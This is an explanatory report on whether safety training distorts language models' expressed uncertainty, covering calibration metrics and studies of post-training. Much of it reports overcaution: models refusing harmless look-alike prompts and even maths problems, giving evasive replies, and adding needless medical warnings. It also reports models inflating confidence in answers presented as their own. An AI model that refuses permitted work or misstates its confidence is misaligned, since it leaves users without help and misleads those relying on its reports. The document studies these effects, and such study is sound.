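# Does Harmlessness Training Distort a Language Model's Expressed Uncertainty on Unrelated Questions?

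## What harmlessness training is and how a model's uncertainty is measured

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train them further to turn them into assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. Part of that further training, called harmlessness training or safety training, teaches a model to refuse, or to handle carefully, requests that could cause harm, such as those involving weapons, fraud or stalking. Most requests have nothing to do with these subjects. But the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce every answer, so training a model to handle dangerous requests can also change its answers about chemistry homework.

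Expressed uncertainty is any sign of doubt that an observer can read from a model, such as a "probably" in the answer or a figure like "80% sure". These signs matter to any person or automated monitor that has to decide whether to rely on an answer.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests such as how to pick a front door lock. A user then asks it which chemical element has the symbol W. Before the safety training, the model answered about 70% of questions of this difficulty correctly and, when asked, put its confidence at about 70%. After the training, it still gets 70% right. If it now reports 55% confidence, or declines questions it could have answered, the training has made it too hesitant. If it reports 90%, the training has made it too confident. The training may also have changed neither its reported confidence nor how often it declines to answer.

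There are three proposed answers. Safety training may make a model hesitant about everything. Preference training of any kind, whether or not it concerns safety, may instead make a model overconfident. Or training may change only how the model reports its confidence, in which case a correction applied afterwards could fix the distortion. Testing any of these requires care about what developers do to a model and what researchers measure.

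### How developers make an assistant, and where safety data enters

Developers first train a base model only to predict text, using trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). A base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, let alone refuse them. All the later training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples of good responses. Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization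 (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and bases the reward on the result.

Harmlessness data can enter at any of these points. Most companies don't publish their training recipes, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete one for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the Instruct version, which answers directly without a long written chain of reasoning, supervised fine-tuning used 2,152,112 prompts, of which 110,295 (about 5%) came from safety collections. In the preference stage, which used DPO, the safety share was 26,671 of 259,922 (about 10%). The final reinforcement learning stage drew on 171,950 prompts in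 mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat, and had no safety category. The total amount of safety data was somewhat larger, because the team started the Instruct model from a fine-tuned checkpoint of its reasoning model, and the data for the smaller version of that reasoning model already included about 90,000 safety prompts.

A safety example for supervised fine-tuning is typically a harmful request followed by a refusal. Preference training instead needs a pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes one team's pairs, in which the rejected answer was whatever the fine-tuned model had produced for the harmful prompt and the preferred answer was a refusal. The team compared refusals written by people with refusals the model produced under special instructions, and chose the model's.

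A model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse any prompt phrased like a harmful one, so developers add harmless prompts with similar phrasing to the training data. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, generated such prompts automatically. They removed the dangerous phrase from a harmful prompt and filled the blank with either a harmful phrase or an innocent one. The resulting prompts differ only in the phrase that should determine whether the model refuses or answers.

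*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at successive stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that test whether a model refuses, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. For the Instruct model, the rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after preference training, and fell to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% in the base model to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 9.8% by the end of training.

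So this model acquired nearly all of its harmlessness in the same stage in which it learned to follow instructions and solve set problems, from a data mix that was roughly 95% about other things. It is well documented that calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, often worsens in post-training. But comparing a base model with the finished assistant can't show whether harmlessness training caused the change, because the two models differ in all of their post-training, not just the safety data. Attributing the change to harmlessness training requires an experiment that varies only the safety data.

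### Five ways to read a model's doubt

The most direct reading comes from the probabilities that the network computes as it writes. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way. For a question $q$ and an answer of three tokens, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, that gives:

$$P(a_1 a_2 a_3 \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times P(a_3 \mid q, a_1, a_2)$$

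The probability a model gives an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens already written. Long answers get small products regardless of quality, so researchers often take the $n$-th root of the product for an answer of $n$ tokens. Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions. Researchers rescale the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D so that they add up to one, and take the largest as the model's confidence.

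Uncertainty is harder to measure in free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that knows the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of any one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability of the meaning. The paper's method is to ask the model the same question many times, with random sampling on, and have another language model reduce each reply to a short answer. If seven replies out of ten reduce to "Paris", the confidence in that answer is 70%. This takes more computation, since every question needs many runs, but it requires no access to the model's internals.

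Researchers can also ask a model how sure it is, and the number or phrase it gives is its stated confidence. This method takes little compute. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that models favour round figures such as 25%, 50% and 75%. The models also sometimes stated confidence below 25% on questions with four options, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A program also has to find the number in the reply before anyone can score it, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats failure at this step as a separate fault from giving a bad number.

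Users mostly see hedges, which are words and phrases that weaken a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". To score a hedge, a researcher has to translate it into a number or a range. Terranova and her co-authors recruited ten crowdworkers for each of seven languages, showed them answers with varying degrees of hedging, and asked for the lowest and highest confidence that the model seemed to have in each. The English ranges were about 23 percentage points wide on average. Scoring "likely" as exactly 0.7 ignores the width of these ranges. It also means assuming that the hedge expresses doubt, when it may serve another purpose.

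The last channel is abstention, where the model declines to answer because it does not know or because the question has no answer. Researchers usually measure it with two rates. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) defines the abstention rate as the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate as the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A good model has a high abstention rate and a low over-abstention rate. Only over-abstention can occur on a trivia question with a known answer.

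These channels can change separately because the model produces them in different ways. Token probabilities and the spread of repeated answers both reflect how the network distributes probability over possible answers. A stated percentage or a hedge is text that the network predicts like any other, so it depends on how the training examples express confidence. Fine-tuning on many replies that open with "I'm not sure, but" could teach a model to write that phrase without changing the probability it gives to "tungsten". Abstention is all or nothing, so a model's uncertainty might grow a good deal without changing a single answer into a refusal to answer, and a slight further increase might then change many.

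Terranova and colleagues tested 23 base and post-trained variants from five model families, each on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. Post-training worsened the calibration of token probabilities and repeated answers, but improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedges. They attribute part of the improvement to post-trained models being better at following instructions to report confidence in a set format. Even so, a researcher who measured only one of these channels would have found only the improvement or only the worsening, depending on the channel.

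In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token-probability confidence on the same answers, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that such gaps matter in practice because people and downstream software generally see only the generated text, so they rely on stated confidence, hedges and abstentions. Token probabilities matter to people who analyse models and to systems with direct access to those probabilities.

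### Scoring confidence against accuracy

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. That requires discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the overall level of confidence.

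The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. A perfect score is zero. The result depends on the choice of bins, which papers seldom justify. The absolute value also removes the direction of the error, so an ECE of 0.10 can mean overconfidence, underconfidence, or a mix of both.

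Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, add a sharper warning in a footnote. On yes-or-no questions, a system that guesses at random and reports 50% every time has a perfect ECE. Two further scores help to guard against being fooled in this way. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

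The confidence in answer $i$ is $\hat{p}_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination. The random guesser above gets 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would get 0.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Because only the ranking matters, adding the same amount to every confidence does not change AUROC.

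An example shows how these scores change when a model becomes more cautious. Suppose a model answers 200 trivia questions. It reports 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 70 right, then reports 60% confidence on the other 100 and gets 60 right. Safety training then lowers every reported confidence by 10 percentage points without changing any answers.

| Answers | Right | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
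|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 surer answers | 70% | 90% | 20 points too high | 80% | 10 points too high |
| 100 less sure answers | 60% | 60% | none | 50% | 10 points too low |

The ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10 before the change and ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.10 after it. AUROC also stays at about 0.55, because the ranking of the answers has not changed. Yet the model's confidence is now too low on the 100 harder questions, where it previously matched accuracy. The Brier score even improves slightly, from 0.245 to 0.235, because squaring gives one gap of 20 points more weight than two gaps of 10. Average confidence falls from 75% to 65%, which equals overall accuracy.

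A model can therefore become more cautious, meaning that its confidence falls, without becoming worse calibrated, meaning that its confidence moves further from its accuracy. In this example, any uniform cut of up to 20 points leaves the ECE at 0.10, while a cut of 30 points doubles it. An overconfident model can thus become somewhat more cautious without its calibration getting worse. Showing that harmlessness training distorts uncertainty requires evidence that confidence has moved further from accuracy or that discrimination has declined, and more hedging is not enough to establish either.

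Abstention can also change the ECE, because declined questions are usually left out of the calculation. If the model in the original 200-answer example declined 20 of the 30 questions it got wrong at 90% confidence, it would get 70 of the remaining 80 at that confidence right, or 87.5%. The ECE would fall from 0.10 to about 0.01, though no reported confidence had changed. If it instead declined 20 of the questions it got right at 90% confidence, the ECE would rise to about 0.12. Calibration figures for a model that sometimes abstains therefore mean little without its abstention rate.

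Reports of calibration should also state the channel and the question format. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* includes a small model, Gemma-3-4B, that got only 15.7% of the questions right. Its ECE was 0.497 from token probabilities and 0.783 from stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated channel on multiple-choice questions, but when they removed the answer options in a check on a few post-trained models, hedges did better, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537. Reading one channel can also disturb another. In their multiple-choice results, the average ECE of token probabilities was 0.11 when the model only had to pick a letter, and 0.28 when it also had to word its confidence in the same reply. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that disagree about which signal is best, and shows that the best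 signal can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are identical.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

A model may decline a question because it has no good answer or because a good answer could do harm. Only the first reason is a sign of uncertainty, but a reply such as "I can't help with that" fits both. If a study counts every such reply as uncertainty, it will overstate how uncertain safety training makes models, because it will include the refusals that the training was meant to produce.

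von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, looked at how the two mix in the data that developers train on. They collected refusals from public fine-tuning and preference datasets, had people label more than 8,600 of them, and arrived at sixteen categories under two headings. "Should not" covers requests that would break the law, invade someone's privacy, spread hazardous information, call for explicit or offensive content, or go against the instructions of the developer who deployed the model. "Cannot" covers tasks that need a missing skill or a missing medium (a text model asked for a picture), questions that rest on an invalid premise, and missing information. The last of these takes in events after the model's training data ends, facts that nobody knows, facts that the training data happened to lack, and requests that leave out something essential, such as a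 plea to fix a program without the program.

The "cannot" and "should not" categories overlap. If a user asks a text-only model for a gory image, the model both cannot and should not comply, and von Recum and colleagues gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive. For this report, it matters more that the same training sets contain both kinds of refusal, often in similar words. This is one plausible way that teaching a model what it should not do might also affect when it says it cannot do something.

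In more recent work, Itai and colleagues use pairs of matched prompts to distinguish three reasons to decline. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" removes the ambiguity. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about a book that does not exist, while the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* has an answer. In the third pair, the harmful request is for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, and its harmless match is for one on drafting a weekly meal plan. Itai and colleagues call all three kinds of declining abstention, but it is clearer to use that word only for the ambiguous film and the invented novel, and to call the response to the lock-picking request a safety refusal.

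Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, make the same distinction between questions beyond a model's knowledge and questions that violate a safety policy. Their prompts also hold the topic fixed. For example, a question about how to find someone's phone number is unanswerable if the person named does not exist, and improper if the person is real and private. Each version is paired with a close variant that the model should answer.

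### What counts as an unrelated question, and what counts as spillover

Spillover is a change in behaviour on questions that the training was not about. Some harmless questions, however, are close to the subject of harmlessness training. The look-alike prompts of Neuwinger and colleagues are designed to be harmless but to resemble harmful ones. In one of their two test sets, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the prompts and Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT refused 3.2%. When safety experts reviewed a sample, they agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels. Refusing these prompts is an error at the boundary of the safety task, so it is weak evidence about how models behave on trivia questions.

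Medical and legal questions pose a different problem. A question about the dose of a common painkiller is harmless, but SORRY-Bench has a category for advice that a model may be unqualified to give, so safety training may well have addressed such questions directly. Extra hedging on them could be what the developer wanted.

A question is unrelated if a full and correct answer would not help anyone do harm, no safety policy requires special care with its subject, and its wording does not resemble a harmful request. It should also have a known answer, so that researchers can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. Most questions in trivia collections such as TriviaQA meet these conditions, but a careful researcher would exclude the ones about poisons and murderers or report them separately.

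To show that harmlessness training spills over onto expressed uncertainty, one would give the training to only one of two copies of a model and ask both unrelated questions. Ettinger and colleagues made a similar pair of models while choosing the data mix for Olmo 3. They trained an earlier model, OLMo 2, on 100,000 general examples plus up to 100,000 safety examples, and compared it with a version trained on only the general examples. With the safety data, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 50.0 to 51.7, while the score on a coding test fell from 23.2 to 14.0. This is spillover, but the content of the safety examples may not be the reason, because adding instruction-following data instead lowered the coding score nearly as much, to 14.6.

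The comparison covered task scores but not confidence, as is normal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3 itself. They found results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration figures.

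## The view that safety training makes models hesitant in general

On this view, a model that learns to withhold answers about weapons or fraud also learns to withhold answers on other topics. The argument starts with what a model learns from safety examples, and several recent experiments support its early steps.

### How caution could spread

Many of the refusals in safety data open with almost the same words, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The sentence fits any request, so a model can get most safety examples roughly right by learning one stock phrase and when to use it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made a similar point about preference training at Anthropic. They thought a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score, and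 that models would learn it more easily than they would learn to be helpful.

A safety training example doesn't show which part of the request made refusal correct. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the refusal follows the whole request, so training can also teach the model to associate refusal with "Can you help me" and "create a video". Xue and colleagues call these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

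To test the idea, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harm from training prompts and keep everything else. For example, it changed a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into one for the steps to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless prompt at three increasing distances from the original. The most distant version of this example asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office. A version of Llama 3 initially refused less than 4% of the closest prompts and less than 4% of the most distant. After fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and ordinary instructions, it refused 71% of the closest and 45% of the most distant.

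Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the same spread mathematically. Suppose a model trains on a prompt $x$ with the reply $y$, here a refusal. The probability that it gives the same reply to some other prompt $x'$ then changes roughly as follows:

$$\Delta P(Y = y \mid x') \propto K^t(x', x)$$

The similarity measure $K^t(x', x)$ is large when a change to the weights that alters the model's output for $x$ at training step $t$ also alters its output for $x'$. Lu and colleagues computed it for harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The similarity was high throughout fine-tuning, so training the model to refuse the harmful prompts also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

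One study fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, and refusal rates on harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests rose above 20%. The study also tracked a prompt that looks nothing like a harmful request, asking the model to describe how a hurricane forms. In the early and middle phases of training, the smallest model assigned a total probability of about 10% to a set of refusals. This is the kind of effect that the argument predicts, although it comes from only one prompt and the model could still have answered it every time.

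If the stock opening drives the spread, removing it should help. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained copies of the same base model on the same harmful requests, changing only the form of the reply. Some replies contained a refusal sentence, some contained reasons for declining, and some contained both. They then tested the models on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that people wrote to look harmful, and on harmful requests from a set called AdvBench. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

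| Form of the reply in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Reasons, with the refusal sentence last | 60% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 3% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% |

Training on reasons alone nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. The loss of safety was small, with the share of harmful requests answered in a second set rising from 2% to 6%. Much of the excess caution therefore came from the boilerplate. But the boilerplate doesn't fully explain over-refusal, since the model trained on reasons alone still failed to answer 29% of the harmless prompts. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods for reducing over-refusal still do little to explain why models trained on correct safety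 labels reject harmless requests.

These experiments concern refusals, so the argument needs a further step to cover expressed uncertainty. The obvious link is that "should not" and "cannot" refusals often share wording. A model that has become more likely to begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't" might then give either kind of reason, including a lack of knowledge. This step is the least tested part of the argument, and it depends partly on whether the two kinds of refusal share internal mechanisms.

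### What Anthropic found in 2022

Anthropic's researchers noticed excessive caution in their models before most of these experiments. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their RLHF models gave the same exaggerated responses to "all remotely sensitive questions", recommending therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all.

Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. The model's harmlessness scores had reached the top end of the range in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the normal range. They attributed part of the problem to their data collection, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but little about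 what a good reply to a harmful request would be. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

So harmlessness training can make a model far more cautious than the question warrants, at least when it outweighs the rest of the training. Developers can reduce this excess caution by changing that balance, which suggests that a finished commercial model may show much less of it than these early versions did.

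In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the remaining evasiveness. They reported that their earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and, after an objectionable request, could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The second fault is closer to general hesitancy, because the later questions may have been harmless. The researchers attributed the problem to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts.

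In the new method, a model criticised and revised its own replies according to short written principles. A model then judged which of two replies was less harmful, and those judgments replaced the human harmlessness ratings. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", and explained its objections when it declined. Too much harmlessness training again produced boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", but this time the assistant added it to most of its replies to hostile prompts instead of giving it in place of an answer.

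### Refusals on factual questions

Replies to hostile or emotional prompts are weak evidence about how a model handles factual questions. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested models directly on factual questions, using a benchmark called UnknownBench. About half of its questions have no answer because they ask about invented things or rest on a false premise, and the rest are similar questions that do have answers. The team counted a reply as a refusal if it contained keywords signalling abstention, apology or denial.

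| Model | Refused, answerable questions | Refused, unanswerable questions | Accuracy on a set of answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 7.1% | 7.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 10.1% | 25.5% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.7% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 13.4% | 30.9% | 37.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 10.5% | 27.5% | 24.1% |

The chat models are the base models after post-training, which includes harmlessness training. At 7 billion parameters, the chat model refused about two fifths more of the answerable questions than the base model did but was about as accurate. A user who asked only questions with known answers would have seen a more hesitant model and no benefit.

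The same figures also count against the view. Post-training raised refusals by 3.0 percentage points on answerable questions and by 18.1 points on unanswerable ones. Since the two halves of the benchmark are about the same size, roughly six in every seven added refusals were on unanswerable questions, where refusing is correct. The base model refused both kinds of question at nearly the same rate, so its refusals gave almost no information about whether a question had an answer. The chat model's refusals were a much better sign that a question had none.

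It is hard to attribute either change to harmlessness training, as with any comparison of a base model and a finished assistant. Vicuna, made from the 7B base model by supervised fine-tuning, had refusal rates close to those of the 7B chat model. Some of the answerable questions are also about real medicines, and a safety refusal on those would count the same as an admission of ignorance. Keyword matching is also imprecise and can miss subtle refusals, according to *FalseReject* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for over-refusal.

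Liu and colleagues also read the models' outputs. Apart from outright refusals, the models rarely expressed uncertainty or hedged unless the prompt told them to. Post-training had not given them a generally hesitant tone, whatever its effect on their willingness to answer.

### Excessive caution in recent models

Even if over-caution is limited to certain subjects, it can do damage there. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, argue that over-cautious answers to health questions harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Such answers can encourage users to keep checking for symptoms or to seek medical tests they don't need. In one example, a user asked whether to worry about rabies after a dog passed very close by and may have touched them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash advised the user to treat any area exposed to saliva and to contact medical authorities.

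Guo and colleagues asked three chatbots 21 such questions. Gemini recommended unnecessary medical visits in 52% of its answers, ChatGPT-5 in 19% and Alibaba's Qwen in none. Qwen acknowledged the low risk in every answer, ChatGPT-5 in 95% and Gemini in 62%. Such overcaution is close to a calibration error, because an answer that treats a negligible risk as a real concern leads the reader to overestimate its probability.

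People usually defend such caution by saying that it does less harm across all users than the opposite mistake. Guo and colleagues reply that many people who look up health questions online are already anxious, and that a chatbot can reassure them about remote risks without neglecting serious ones. That seems right for the rabies question, though it is harder to apply where the risk is unclear. Their measurements are only a rough guide, because two members of the team with experience of OCD wrote the questions, one of them labelled the answers, and a second rater who checked ten answers agreed only moderately with the labels overall. Guo and colleagues also did not test the same models without safety training, so the caution could have come from elsewhere, such as medical websites in the training text.

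Larger tests measure how often models refuse harmless prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models. On OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of these prompts, including a request for help with a website about debatable topics and free speech. It refused 4.22% of XSTest prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of OR-Bench prompts and 0.44% of XSTest prompts.

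Across models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. If learning to refuse harmful requests always made a model refuse harmless ones, the models that complied least with harmful prompts should have refused the most harmless ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, complying with only 0.16% of the harmful prompts. Lu and colleagues found that both kinds of refusal rose together as they gave a single model more safety training. These results are compatible. More training of the same kind may well spread caution, while differences in data and method between developers have a larger effect on how far it spreads.

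### Sensitive-looking questions and unrelated ones

The main objection to the view is that most of this evidence concerns questions that look sensitive, such as the prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench or the health questions about rabies and chest pain. A model can misjudge those and still answer an unrelated question without hesitation, such as which element has the symbol W.

Xue and colleagues also tested their models on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They started with "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which refused none of the problems. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals and about 22,000 general instructions, the Llama model refused 95.75% of the problems and the Qwen model 30.4%. In some experiments that add only safety data, models also refuse more trivia questions. Teaching a model to refuse can therefore make it decline questions that have nothing to do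 with harm, even when the training includes many ordinary examples.

But the effect depended heavily on how the models were trained. When the team replaced the general instructions with 248 harmless prompts built from the refusal triggers, the two models refused 0.99% and 0% of the mathematics problems. The team also trained the Llama model with reinforcement learning, using the general instructions again. Its refusals on a difficult part of OR-Bench, made up of harmless prompts that look dangerous, rose from 17% to 98%, yet it still refused none of the mathematics problems.

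Other tests on ordinary requests gave mixed results. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares safety methods for models that reason in writing before they answer. On 500 everyday instructions, one existing method often raised refusals substantially, while another lowered them.

Caution might also spread in forms other than refusal. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked a Mistral model how much of $10 it would stake on an even chance of doubling or losing the money. Its average stake was $6.98. After fine-tuning on about 60 examples of harmlessness, it staked exactly $5.00 every time. Fine-tuning on helpfulness examples instead lowered the average to $4.98, so the drop was not specific to harmlessness. A model trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty together staked only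 $1.82, but it had also seen three times as many examples. Because the question states the odds, a smaller stake reflects a different attitude to risk rather than more doubt about any fact.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Meta's own tests on ordinary requests. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on the chat models that Liu and colleagues tested, describes an experiment in which researchers varied the amount of safety data in fine-tuning and counted false refusals, excluding replies in which the model declined for lack of ability or knowledge. More safety data produced more false refusals, but the rate on ordinary requests was only about 0.05% even with all of the safety data. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. However, a count of refusals would miss a model that still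 answered but sounded less sure.

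## The view that overconfidence comes from preference training, not from harmlessness

Studies that measure how confident models are in the answers they give, rather than how often they decline to answer, mostly find that post-training makes models overconfident. On this view, overconfidence is the main distortion, and it comes from preference training, which rewards some answers over others whatever the subject. If so, a model would still be overconfident after a developer removed every safety example from its training data.

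### Calibration before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives an early and much-cited demonstration. It plots the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers against its accuracy on part of the MMLU exam, for both the base model and the finished assistant. The base model was close to perfectly calibrated, and the assistant was clearly less so. OpenAI also reported that post-training made the model more factual, so the same training can improve a model's answers while making its confidence less reliable. But comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which part of the training was responsible.

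Comparisons like this one usually change the prompt as well as the model. A base model gets its question as plain text, while an assistant gets it in a chat format, with markers that show which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two changes. They took six open models, each available in a base version and an instruction-tuned (post-trained) version, and ran the tuned version on MMLU both with and without the chat format. They read confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. These are the expected calibration errors:

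| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Instruction tuning raised the average ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy rose at both steps, by 3.7 points and then 1.1. Calibration got worse in all six models, but the effect of tuning ranged from about 2 points in the larger Llama model to 32 in the smaller Gemma. With a spread that wide, the details of each developer's training probably matter a good deal.

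Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then measured the models' confidence in three ways. They asked whether an answer was correct and recorded the probability of "true", asked for a percentage, and asked for a choice from seven phrases running from "very low" to "very high". The tuned models had a higher ECE than their base versions on all three measures.

This seems to contradict Terranova and colleagues, who found that post-training improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedges. The results probably differ because the teams asked different questions. Terranova's team asked models about the answers they had given, while Sanz-Guerrero's team asked about all four options in turn. Three of those options were wrong, so a model that approved of every answer it saw would score very badly. The tuned models came close to approving of every answer. A model's confidence in the four competing options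 should add up to 100%, but when the options appeared as the assistant's own answers, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

The totals were lower, at 135% to 243%, when the same options appeared in the user's message. Moving an identical answer from the user's message to the assistant's raised confidence by an average of 16 percentage points on the true-or-false measure, 18 points on stated percentages and 27 points on the verbal scale. A tendency to agree with users would have made confidence higher when the answer was in the user's message. Confidence was also higher for answers in the assistant's message on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options. The gap was 8 to 22 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

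Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and argue that a model treats having produced an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it. The models had not chosen these answers, since the researchers inserted each option themselves, so the extra confidence came from where the answer stood in the conversation. Some of it may also come from wording, because one version of the prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

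None of this involves dangerous requests, and it is hard to see why learning to refuse lock-picking questions would make a model more confident in a wrong answer about chemistry. But all six tuned models went through their developers' full post-training, including whatever safety data it contained. Attributing their overconfidence to preference training therefore requires a reason to expect that effect and a comparison between stages of training.

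### Why predicting text produces calibration and rewards do not

Base models' calibration is surprising, since nobody trains them to estimate how often they are right. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to the pre-training loss, the quantity that training reduces. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next, and confidence that is too high or too low makes it larger than it needs to be.

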